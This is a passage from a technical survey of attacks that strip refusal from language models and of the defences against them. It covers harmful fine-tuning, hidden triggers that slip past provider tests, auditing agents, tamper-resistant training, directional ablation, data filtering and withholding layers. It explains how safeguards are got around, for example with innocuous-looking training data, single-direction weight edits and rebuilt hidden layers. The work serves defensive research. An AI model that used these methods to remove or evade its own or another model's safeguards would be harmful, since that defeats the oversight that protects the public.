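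In their most direct test, they protected those tokens by changing the training objective so that the probabilities of the first five could not move far from the original model's, while later tokens were left much freer. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2's attack success rate was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. For a Gemma model, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. Training Llama-2 to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, with little loss in summary quality. The loss was larger on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Training on harmless data barely reduced Gemma's refusals even without the constraint, so this accidental damage varies between models.

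A provider could build such a constraint into its service. It would not stop a downloader, who chooses the training objective.

The account also fits findings about activations. Zhao and colleagues located the refusal signal at the markers just before the reply, where the model computes its first token. A small change to the weights that weakens the signal there could alter the opening, and the rest of the reply would follow from that. Nobody seems to have traced this whole sequence in one model.

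The claim that safety training is shallow has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations read at suitable marker tokens separate harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. So the information needed to detect harm is still present deep into a reply, and only its effect on the output is shallow. Changing the training can also reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly three models suppressed unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training, so standard training evidently has some effect at that depth, but a weaker one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the idea of shallow safety training in selected models but doesn't show that such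 training affects only style.

### Screening by providers

A hosted provider can inspect the customer's data before training and test the model afterward. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues checked their 100 harmful examples with OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The fine-tuning service's screening stopped none of them. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score, so a better screen was already possible.

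The same researchers also wrote ten training examples with no openly harmful content, and neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools flagged them. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples raised the rate of successful attacks on the model from 0% to 87.3%.

Providers can also add safety examples to the data a customer submits. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the attack success rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

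Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a two-stage check for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. If the service finds harmful content above a set severity in the training data, the job fails. If the data passes, the service holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. The document lists four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. It lists no separate category for hacking or biological weapons.

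Testing the finished model can miss harmful behavior, because the provider may not know which requests bring it out. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a model whose attack success rate was 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% under conditions known only to the customer.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to detect adversarial fine-tuning by having a language model investigate each job. Their auditor could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and design its own tests. They ran it on eight attacks from the literature, all of which got past ordinary data moderation, and on five harmless jobs.

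With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Reading the data alone caught only 23.1%, and running a standard test of harmful requests alone caught 19.4%. Combining several audits of the same job looks promising. When no false alarms were allowed and the auditor could only read the data and question the models, a single audit caught 5.6% of attacks, while a second-level auditor that reviewed ten audits caught 49.4%.

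These rates are rough. The auditor examined each of the five harmless jobs 20 times, so a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. Some of the high risk scores for harmless jobs were also reasonable, because the training had slightly weakened the model's refusals.

Even if the 1% false-positive rate is accurate, it could be a problem in practice. If a provider had 10,000 legitimate jobs and 20 malicious ones, the auditor would flag about 100 legitimate jobs and 11 malicious ones, so about nine in ten flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. The provider would need to have people review the flags or accept a lower detection rate.

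*DataShield* (2026) proposes screening honest customers' data before training starts to find examples that would weaken refusal. It measures how far each example shifts the model along a direction associated with compliance, and filters out those that shift it most toward compliance. This requires access to activations, which the provider has but the customer usually doesn't.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Since July 2, 2026, it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). Microsoft still offers hosted training, and in February 2026 it extended the training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (Microsoft, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026).

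### The customer and the downloader

*Surgery* (2026) notes that hosted fine-tuning makes the provider fully responsible for safety, because the provider both trains the altered model and runs it. The provider also controls each stage, and a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights.

| | Hosted customer | Downloader |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Their own data and the model's replies | All weights and activations |
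| What the attacker chooses | The data and perhaps a few settings | Everything about the training |
| Before training | Provider can screen the data and reject the job | Developer can do nothing |
| Before use | Provider can test the model and block it | Developer can do nothing |
| During use | Provider can log requests and filter replies | Developer can do nothing |
| After discovery | Provider can withdraw the model and close the account | Copies stay in circulation |

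Providers choose how much of this control to use. On its model-hosting platform, Microsoft applies content filters by default when a model runs and does not let customers download the models they have fine-tuned there. But its safety evaluation for GPT-4o stores only the verdict on whether a model is deployable, partly to protect customers' privacy. This leaves less evidence for later investigating a pattern of failed attempts.

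Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose very different risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model and a downloaded one would each answer 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. If half of the malicious jobs get through screening and a filter then stops 80% of the harmful replies, an average attempt on the hosted service gets harmful answers to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9% of requests. The downloader gets 90%. An attacker who gets past the screening might also know how to avoid the filter, which would narrow the gap. The provider can also link failed attempts to a customer's account, while a downloader can fail in private as often as they like.

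The difference between fine-tuning through an API and fine-tuning downloaded weights grows over time. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23, 2026, and no customer has a copy. Altered versions of Llama-2 from the same period will still run on any suitable computer, and any number of people can use an adapter that one person made.

The strongest hosted models are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of the strongest open-weight models in capability, according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cite. A harmful answer from a hosted model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than one from an open-weight model. For the same reason, a provider that offers fine-tuning on its best model needs better screening than one that offers it only on older models.

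## Whether training can make refusal survive tampering

Once people have downloaded a model, any protection has to be in its weights already. Several research groups have tried to build in this protection, usually called tamper resistance, by training models to keep refusing, or to become useless for harmful purposes, after someone alters them. Most of these defences work fairly well against the kind of tampering their designers trained against, but much less well against other kinds.

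### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and attacks a copy of it by fine-tuning the copy on harmful data for 64 updates. The developer then measures how harmful the copy has become and uses that measurement to adjust the original model so that the next attack will be less effective. This process is repeated many times.

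If θ stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the change that an attack makes to them, TAR looks for weights that minimise

λ · L_harm(θ + a(θ)) + L_keep(θ)

L_harm measures harm after the attack, and λ sets how much it counts. L_keep measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities before any attack. The attack depends on θ, and tracing that dependence through 64 updates would take a lot of computation. TAR therefore treats a(θ) as fixed, computes the adjustment that would make the attacked copy safer, and applies it to the original.

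The definition of L_harm matters a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss high, it learned to make that loss explode for the first few updates, after which the attacker recovered. When they instead rewarded the attacked copy for being uncertain about every next token of harmful text, the defense eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

TAR's best results are for hiding knowledge. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. With TAR, it averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods. But TAR also lowered its score on a test of other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The benefit for refusal was much smaller. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without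 it, and the model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes a different defence, SEAM, which lets the attacker fine-tune the model but makes the attempt ruin it. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the training loss, which has one number for each weight. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary text. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to improve the harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary text by about

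−η (g_h · g_b)

In most models, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers (g_h) and the gradient of the ordinary loss (g_b) point partly in the same direction, because writing any fluent text draws on the same skills. Suppose g_h = (1, 2) and g_b = (2, 1). Their dot product is 4, so a training step of −0.1 g_h lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.4. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. If g_b is (−2, −1) instead, the same step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.4, so the model gets worse at everything else as it gets better at harmful answers.

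A short attack might finish before the damage builds up. SEAM therefore also trains the model away from harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps, which do more damage.

### How claims of durability fail

It is hard to tell whether such a defence works. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this by re-testing RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its activations for harmful text into noise, and the version of TAR that hides biological knowledge. The paper left out TAR's version for refusal because its claimed benefit was only marginal.

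The original test of RepNoise fed the attacker's training data to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. In several cases, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. Two had originally failed completely and one had partly worked. For all three, the best of the five runs recovered more than 60% accuracy on the biology test, close to the unprotected model's score. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported. But if an attack works 30% of the time, a single run will probably fail, while at least one of five will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

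Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable, including replacing the original training code with a widely used public library and using a slightly different training schedule. The schedule mattered because TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few updates so large that they broke the model. An attack that avoided this early instability mostly succeeded.

The format of the test mattered too. An early public version of TAR scored no better than guessing on questions in the standard format, but above 45% when the same questions were put in the model's usual chat format and the researchers read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning TAR on text that was not about biological weapons also restored most of its score. Such text can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have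 been in the model. Similarly, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's harmful answers.

They also object to averaging over attacks. TAR's main biology results average more than two dozen attacks, 20 of which are variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, but an attacker would use whichever works best. The paper compares the problem to rating safes, where one standard certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similarly specific claim about a model would be useful even if the model were not secure in general, and so would a defence that only stopped honest users from weakening refusal by accident. In Hossain and colleagues' later benchmark, at least one attack succeeded against each of the five tamper-resistant models, which supports the broader doubt about such defences.

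### Defences against fine-tuning, tested with ablation

These re-tests used only fine-tuning, the attack the defences were designed to resist. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried directional ablation instead. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and tested them on BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful requests. They edited the weights, though an attacker can get the same effect by changing activations.

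The table gives attack success rates, with each model's score on the MMLU knowledge test before any attack.

| Defence | No attack | One random edit | One edit chosen on other requests | Best of 96 edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – | – | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 26% | 47.4% |

The researchers made 96 differently edited versions of each model and, for the best-of-96 figures, counted a request as answered if any version answered it, so no single version complied with 73% or 85% of the requests. A randomly chosen edit had almost no effect, but an attacker can test the edits on a separate set of requests and use the one that works best. For SEAM, the edit chosen this way got harmful answers to 58% of the test requests, so one altered file would be enough to undo most of the protection.

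TAR looks much stronger by this measure. Some of its 26% may be false positives. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of replies, with independent errors, it would count about 17% of requests as answered after 96 attempts at each, even if the model had answered none. However, the TAR model had also lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU, and a less capable model is less useful to an attacker.

TAR's results also vary widely within the same paper. On the AdvBench benchmark, its best-of-96 rate was 62%. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails with the same Llama model, ablation succeeded on 99% of requests with no defence, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. It is therefore hard to say how much resistance to ablation TAR provides, but SEAM fairly clearly provides little.

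Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each step, it simulates ablation, finds the layer where ablation does most to restore harmful answers, and trains the model to be less likely to give them when ablated there. In the separate comparison, ART cut ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. Adding ART to TAR gave success rates of 67% for ablation and 43% for fine-tuning, the best combination they found. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART cut ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

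*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reaches the same conclusion with other models. It tested a Qwen3.5 model, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. It used two kinds of attack that involve no training. One combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten start to the answer, and the other ablated refusal in the activations. These attacks substantially increased harmful responses, including in models with safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

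### Why resisting a stronger attacker may not stop a weaker one

Someone who can fine-tune all of a model's weights is in one sense more powerful than someone who can only ablate a direction, because every ablation is equivalent to some change to the weights. A model that resisted every possible weight change would therefore also resist ablation, but nobody has tested a defence against every possible change. TAR and SEAM train against changes that an attacker reaches by following gradients. These are a small part of what the attacker could do, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to ablation.

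Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, each following the gradient of the training loss at that point. TAR and SEAM change what those steps do to the model. Ablation instead measures a difference between two sets of activations and removes it in a single edit, without computing the harmful gradient that SEAM's defense relies on. If refusal still depends mainly on one direction after the defensive training, ablation should still work.

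The reverse also holds, since ART made ablation harder but fine-tuning no harder. Resistance to one method is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another, even when the second needs less access, money or skill. A developer would have to test each kind of access separately, and an attacker who holds all the weights needs only one method to work.

### Training a model to rebuild refusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, another defence against ablation. During fine-tuning, it removes the refusal direction from randomly chosen layers and tokens while still training the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that direction is repeatedly removed, the model has to learn other ways to refuse. Some training examples also begin with the start of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to stop and refuse partway through. This addresses the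 weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues called shallow safety alignment.

On Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded on 92.5% of harmful requests with the original model and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. Ordinary refusal training on the same data only reduced the figure to 83.5%, so the simulated ablation accounted for most of the drop. The results were similar for a Gemma model (78.9% before, 0.0% after) but weaker for Llama 2 7B, where ablation still succeeded 36.9% of the time. A Mistral model still answered 73.5% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks.

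The side effects were moderate. Conversation scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points out of 10 across the four models, but ordinary refusal training lowered them by 0.3 to 1.2 points, so the simulated ablation may not have caused the drop. The Llama 3 version refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 20.0% after the same training without simulated ablation and 49.5% when the training removed the direction everywhere instead of at random.

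DeepRefusal's effectiveness depends on how developers apply it. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 73.5% of the time when ablation was less frequent during training, and 75.8% of the time when the researchers recalculated the refusal direction as training went on. They also exclude fine-tuning from their threat model, so the low figures for ablation are weak evidence of how DeepRefusal would hold up against an attacker who can train the model.

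*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) tries to mislead the attacker's measurement. It adds a strong signal that appears on harmful requests but has nothing to do with refusal, so an attacker who compares average activations finds and removes the decoy instead. Young reports that this cut the success of one automated edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Russinovich points out in *Fool's Gold* (2026) that an attacker who knows about the decoy can bring success back up to 65% by estimating the refusal direction again.

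This defence is not designed to stop fine-tuning either, or attackers who have the original model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* justifies this by saying that most people who remove refusal from open-weight models use automated tools that involve no training. If so, a defence against those tools could reduce casual misuse even though a more capable attacker would get around it.

### False answers after tampering

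In Fool's Gold, Russinovich assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the altered model's answers untrustworthy. The method trains a model under simulated ablation to answer hazardous requests fluently and confidently but get a critical detail wrong. Separate training on the unaltered model largely preserves its refusals and ordinary answers.

A harmless test shows that a model can learn to behave differently depending on whether someone has ablated it. Russinovich trained a Qwen model to write a meaningless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After training under simulated ablation, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its replies when intact and 99.98% when ablated. After ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%.

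The main tests covered eight models and requests about chemical and biological hazards. A language model judged whether each answer had a flaw that would make the procedure fail. Seven models met the targets set in advance, and the table shows four of those and the one that failed. All figures describe models after ablation. The last column is the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could assemble a fully correct answer from 64 attempts.

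| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Correct answer assembled from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 45% | 73% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B (failed) | 14% | 20% | – |

Repeated attempts help the attacker when the model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. If a model gives the right value for some quantity in 40% of its answers and its mistakes are scattered over many other values, the right value is the most common one. But if the other 60% all give the same wrong value, the most common value is wrong. Qwen3.5 27B seems closer to the first case. In a larger test of Qwen3 14B, an attacker who trusted only clear majorities accepted 15 assembled answers, and 10 of them contained a critical error.

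Some further training does not help the attacker either. When Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward the defended Qwen3 14B for complying, without checking whether its answers were correct, more than half of its answers remained flawed. The defence is much weaker against an attacker who has outside information. Fine-tuning the defended model on hazardous answers from another model with its safeguards removed cut the rate of flawed answers from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for the undefended model.

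Fool's Gold has no effect on a prompt attack against the unaltered model, since the false answers appear only after tampering. It also fails if the original model is public, because the attacker can use that instead, so it suits only new releases. Training took about 30 hours for the Gemma model.

The most serious objection is that a wrong answer about a dangerous procedure may itself be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' naturally flawed answers. People who use altered models for legitimate purposes, sometimes without knowing how they were altered, could also receive confident falsehoods. Even before any tampering, the defence made gpt-oss slightly more likely to give specific wrong answers about harmless laboratory protocols. Russinovich says that making the false answers reliably safe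 remains an unsolved problem for deploying the method.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences leave hazardous knowledge in the weights and are meant to control access to it or spoil its use. Filtering the pretraining data keeps much of that knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a model trained on filtered data resisted later fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. An attacker who removes refusal from such a model still has to teach it the missing facts, which takes suitable data and much more training than the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

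Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. However, a developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. A developer also can't apply filtering to a model it has already trained.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can work when it removes data from an entire scientific or engineering domain. It does not seem to work for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for abilities that are hard to separate from useful ones, such as attacking computer systems, which requires much of the same knowledge as defending them.

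Filtering also controls only what is in the weights. A filtered model can still reason and follow instructions, so it can use hazardous information from the prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found this in their own filtered models. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore get considerable help from a filtered model, and refusal would be the main obstacle. This is a reason to combine filtering with the other defences, even though each is weak alone.

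### Whether newer models are harder to alter

If developers were building resistance into their models, newer releases should keep more of their refusal after an edit. The creator of one editing method says that older models lose refusal easily and that removing a direction often fails on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases.

He used two families of edits. Direction-based edits remove one or several refusal directions. The other family adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that its outputs for harmful requests look more like its outputs for harmless ones. Each edit had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's answers to harmless requests.

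The middle columns of the table show how many percentage points higher the newer model's refusal rate was than the older model's, first as released and then after each family of edits. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any edit produced in the older model and in the newer one.

| Older and newer model | As released | Direction-based edits, average | Optimised edit | Lowest refusal rate, older and newer |
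|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Newer models were not always harder to alter than their predecessors. From the older model to the newer one, the share of requests still refused after editing changed by −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and by −26 to +34 for the optimised edit. The two kinds of edit sometimes gave different results for the same pair of models. Olmo 3.1 resisted the removal of directions far better than its predecessor, but the optimised edit worked about equally well on both. The optimised edit removed almost all of Gemma 4's refusal, whereas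 Gemma 2 still refused more than a quarter of requests after it.

Many of these differences could be noise. Young ran each edit once on the larger models, and repeated runs on the two smallest suggest that two runs on equally resistant models would typically differ by about 13 points. Only OLMo's increase under direction-based edits clearly exceeded this variation by both of his ways of estimating it. The results also depend on which requests are tested. Gemma's increase under direction-based edits came entirely from requests for malicious code, where the newer model kept 49 points more refusal, while on the public benchmarks it kept 7 points less.

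Some of the resistance may come from the models' design rather than their safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can leave part of an ablated direction in place. Correcting one edit for this rescaling lowered Gemma 4's remaining refusal by another 20 points, but it also lowered the model's average score on tests of ability by 21 points. A developer could mistake this effect of the design for successful safety training.

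An attacker cares less about the average edit than about the best one. For every newer model, at least one edit removed about 80% or more of the original refusal. Other people have done better than Young did with his fixed search budget. Their publicly available altered versions of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, and those of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%. Average ability scores stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

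## Releasing a model with part of it withheld

No training method has yet reliably prevented people who have all of a model's weights from removing its refusals. A developer could instead release most of a model and withhold a few layers or a secret key. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a possible step towards an open-weight release. They note that it isn't one in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model on their own.

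### Three designs

In one design, the whole model sits on the user's machine, but secure hardware seals off some of its layers. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, which *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) describes as an isolated area that protects code and data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. According to *SecureInfer* (2025), enclosing a whole large model is often infeasible because these areas have limited memory and slow computation down. *SecureInfer* keeps part of the model in the secure area and runs the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Models small enough for a phone are easier to protect. *TZ-LLM* (2025) protects them with Arm's TrustZone hardware, resizing the secure memory as needed and letting secure and ordinary software take turns using the device's AI chip.

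Another design splits the model between the user's machine and the developer's server. The two must exchange activations for every token, which causes delays. Casper and colleagues say that most research on splitting has other goals, such as running large models on small devices or keeping the user's text private from the developer.

A developer can also publish a file that contains all of a model's weights but works fully only with a key. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, could in principle do this for a whole model, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a useful language model has. A method that needs less computation scrambles the order of a small share of the weights, and the key gives the correct order.

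### Copying and refusal

Researchers designed most of these systems to stop attackers from copying a model to use it without paying or without the developer's control. But someone who wants to remove refusal may be a paying customer who can already run the sealed layers on their own machine or reach the server through their account. They can use the withheld part without copying it.

For the withheld part to protect refusal as well, four things have to be true:

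- The model's refusals depend on the withheld part.
- The user can't offset the withheld part's contribution by changing the exposed weights, or the activations that pass between the two parts.
- The user can't rebuild the withheld part cheaply.
- The exposed part is of little use alone.

Protection against copying needs only the last two, and researchers have tested both directly. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on removing refusal from a model with some of its layers withheld, so the evidence on the other two comes from complete models.

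### Recovering a last layer

The final matrix of a language model, W, is the easiest part to rebuild. It turns a short vector g into a much longer list s of token scores:

s = Wg

Suppose g has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each list of scores has five entries, but every list is a weighted sum of the two columns of W. An attacker who collects enough lists can see that only two of them are linearly independent, which reveals the length of g. The lists also reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

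Carlini and colleagues used this attack to recover the final matrices of two small OpenAI models, whose vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the vector and did not try to extract the matrix, to protect the weights. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, because the steps before that layer are not linear. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

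Recovering this matrix is easier for someone who holds the rest of the model than it was for Carlini and colleagues. The exposed layers compute g, so the user knows both g and s and can recover W without the unknown change of coordinates. If g has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent examples are enough to solve for W exactly. A complete layer, with attention and feed-forward blocks, is harder to recover because there is no simple set of equations to solve.

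### Hiding the bottom or the top

An attacker can still try to train a substitute for a complete layer. Huang, Li and colleagues tested this attack in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024; presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025). Their system, SOLID, is for organisations such as hospitals that want to customise a model but must keep their data on their own machines. It seals a few of the bottom layers, which process the text first, and leaves the rest open.

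They assumed that the attacker knows the design of the hidden layers, can query the model freely, and can see both its answers and the vectors that the hidden layers produce. The attacker puts randomly initialised layers in place of the hidden ones and trains the result to imitate the original. The main measure of success is the distillation ratio:

R = average score of the copy / average score of the original

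Huang and colleagues computed this for a range of benchmarks and took the average. The table shows results for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers. The first three columns of figures describe the attacker's copy. The last gives an honest customer's accuracy on legal questions after fine-tuning the exposed part of the model.

| Hidden layers | Distillation ratio | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics | Law, after customisation |
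|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 63.1% | 53.2% | 94.2% |
| Bottom two | 21.7% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Top two | 74.9% | 63.6% | 27.8% | 93.9% |
| All | 22.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

A ratio of 21.7% overstates how much of the original's ability the copy kept, because it includes points that guessing would earn. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 25%, so a copy that scores 23.2% has learned nothing useful. Its ratio on that test is still 23.2 / 63.1, or 37%. Hiding the bottom two layers protected the model as well as hiding all 80. With the top two hidden, the copy matched the original on MMLU and kept about half of the original's ability in mathematics.

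More data did not help the attacker much. On the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, going from 51,000 to 500,000 training examples raised the ratio from 25.3% to 25.8% with the bottom layer hidden, and from 86.5% to 96.9% with the top layer hidden. Training the substitute layers to reproduce the hidden layers' output vectors worked no better on the 70-billion-weight model.

The layers that give good protection when hidden differ between models. In the smaller Llama, hiding any layer in roughly the bottom half gave good protection. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, hiding the first two layers gave a ratio of about 29%, but hiding the next two gave 56%. In a model with only 350 million weights, hiding the middle layers gave the best protection.

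Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why the bottom layers are harder to replace. They consider an infinitely deep model in which one layer is hidden and the attacker has exact copies of all the others. If the hidden layer is below some critical depth, and the attacker replaces it with one produced by a random process such as training, the copied model almost certainly ends up with the same vector for every token in a text, which makes the words indistinguishable. If the hidden layer is above that depth, this collapse isn't guaranteed.

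The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. The theorem's layers contain only a simplified form of attention, with no feed-forward blocks, and the size of their weights is limited. In the proof, the part that the tokens' vectors have in common doubles at each layer, while the differences between them grow by a smaller factor. If that factor were 1.8, the differences relative to the common part would be multiplied by 0.9 at each layer, and after 80 layers they would be about 0.02% of their original relative size. But the same reasoning applies to the original model's layers, so taken literally it implies that the original would also collapse on nearly any text. Ordinary attention also does not generally double the common part.

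They still tested only three ways of training a copy, all starting from layers with random weights. An attacker might do better by starting from a related model. Safety fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, so if a developer has published the pretrained version of a model in full, its bottom layers are probably close to the ones withheld from the chat version. Nobody seems to have tried starting from those layers. Casper and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort needed to rebuild withheld layers depends on the model's size, its design and the share withheld.

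### The exposed part alone

Withholding a very small part of a model can make the rest useless until someone repairs it. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft project, splits individual weight matrices instead of separating whole layers. It writes each chosen matrix as a sum of simple pieces, keeps the few largest on a secure server and puts the rest on the user's machine. In three models, removing fewer than ten pieces from certain kinds of matrix in a single layer almost stopped the exposed part from working. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 10 to several thousand.

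They then tried to restore the exposed part of Phi-2 by fine-tuning it for ten passes over public instruction data. This had limited success, and less when more of the model was withheld. Skipping whole layers also did more damage near the bottom of a model than near the top, which agrees with the results for SOLID. So withholding a well-chosen part of a model can make a stolen file nearly worthless, at least to a thief with a modest budget.

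A customer who can run the withheld part can use the full model, no matter how poorly the exposed part performs alone. Whether that customer can remove refusal depends on where refusal comes from and what the customer can change.

### Whether refusal depends on the withheld part

Withholding part of a model protects refusal only if that part keeps the model refusing after the user has removed the refusal signal from everything else. It isn't enough that the model can't run without the withheld layers, because everything the model does depends on them in that sense.

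An experiment by Shi and colleagues on a 320-billion-weight model gives a rough idea of whether withholding part of a model could preserve its refusals, if we treat the weights they left unedited as the withheld part. When they left only the attention weights unedited, a tiny share of the matrices involved, the model still refused about two thirds of harmful requests. A developer might therefore preserve much of a model's refusal by withholding a small, well-chosen part, provided that users could only remove the refusal signal from their own weights.

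The best-protected layers in SOLID are unlikely to be that part. When Zong and colleagues transplanted refusal between models, feed-forward weights and the middle layers mattered most, whereas SOLID seals the bottom layers. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found that safety-related directions develop gradually. The accuracy of predicting harmfulness from activations had about levelled off partway through the model, but the signal kept getting stronger in later layers. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that refusal is spread more widely in many newer models than in 2024 models, particularly in mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of experts per layer. The strength of the refusal signal in a layer was also a poor guide to how much effect editing that layer would have, so a developer couldn't safely choose which layers to withhold by measuring the signal alone.

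A developer could try to concentrate refusal in the withheld layers during the safety fine-tune. SOLID and SLIP do not attempt this.

### Working around the withheld part

Even if the withheld layers produced all of a model's refusals, their output would still pass through the residual stream, where the user can remove the refusal direction before running the next layer. The user may not need access to many layers, since Kazemi and colleagues suppressed refusal by changing a single neuron.

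A hidden layer at the very top would be harder to get around, but the top layers are the easiest for attackers to rebuild. The bottom layers are the hardest to rebuild, but hiding them lets users edit every layer after them. A developer who wants to protect both the model and its refusals by hiding the same few layers therefore has to compromise.

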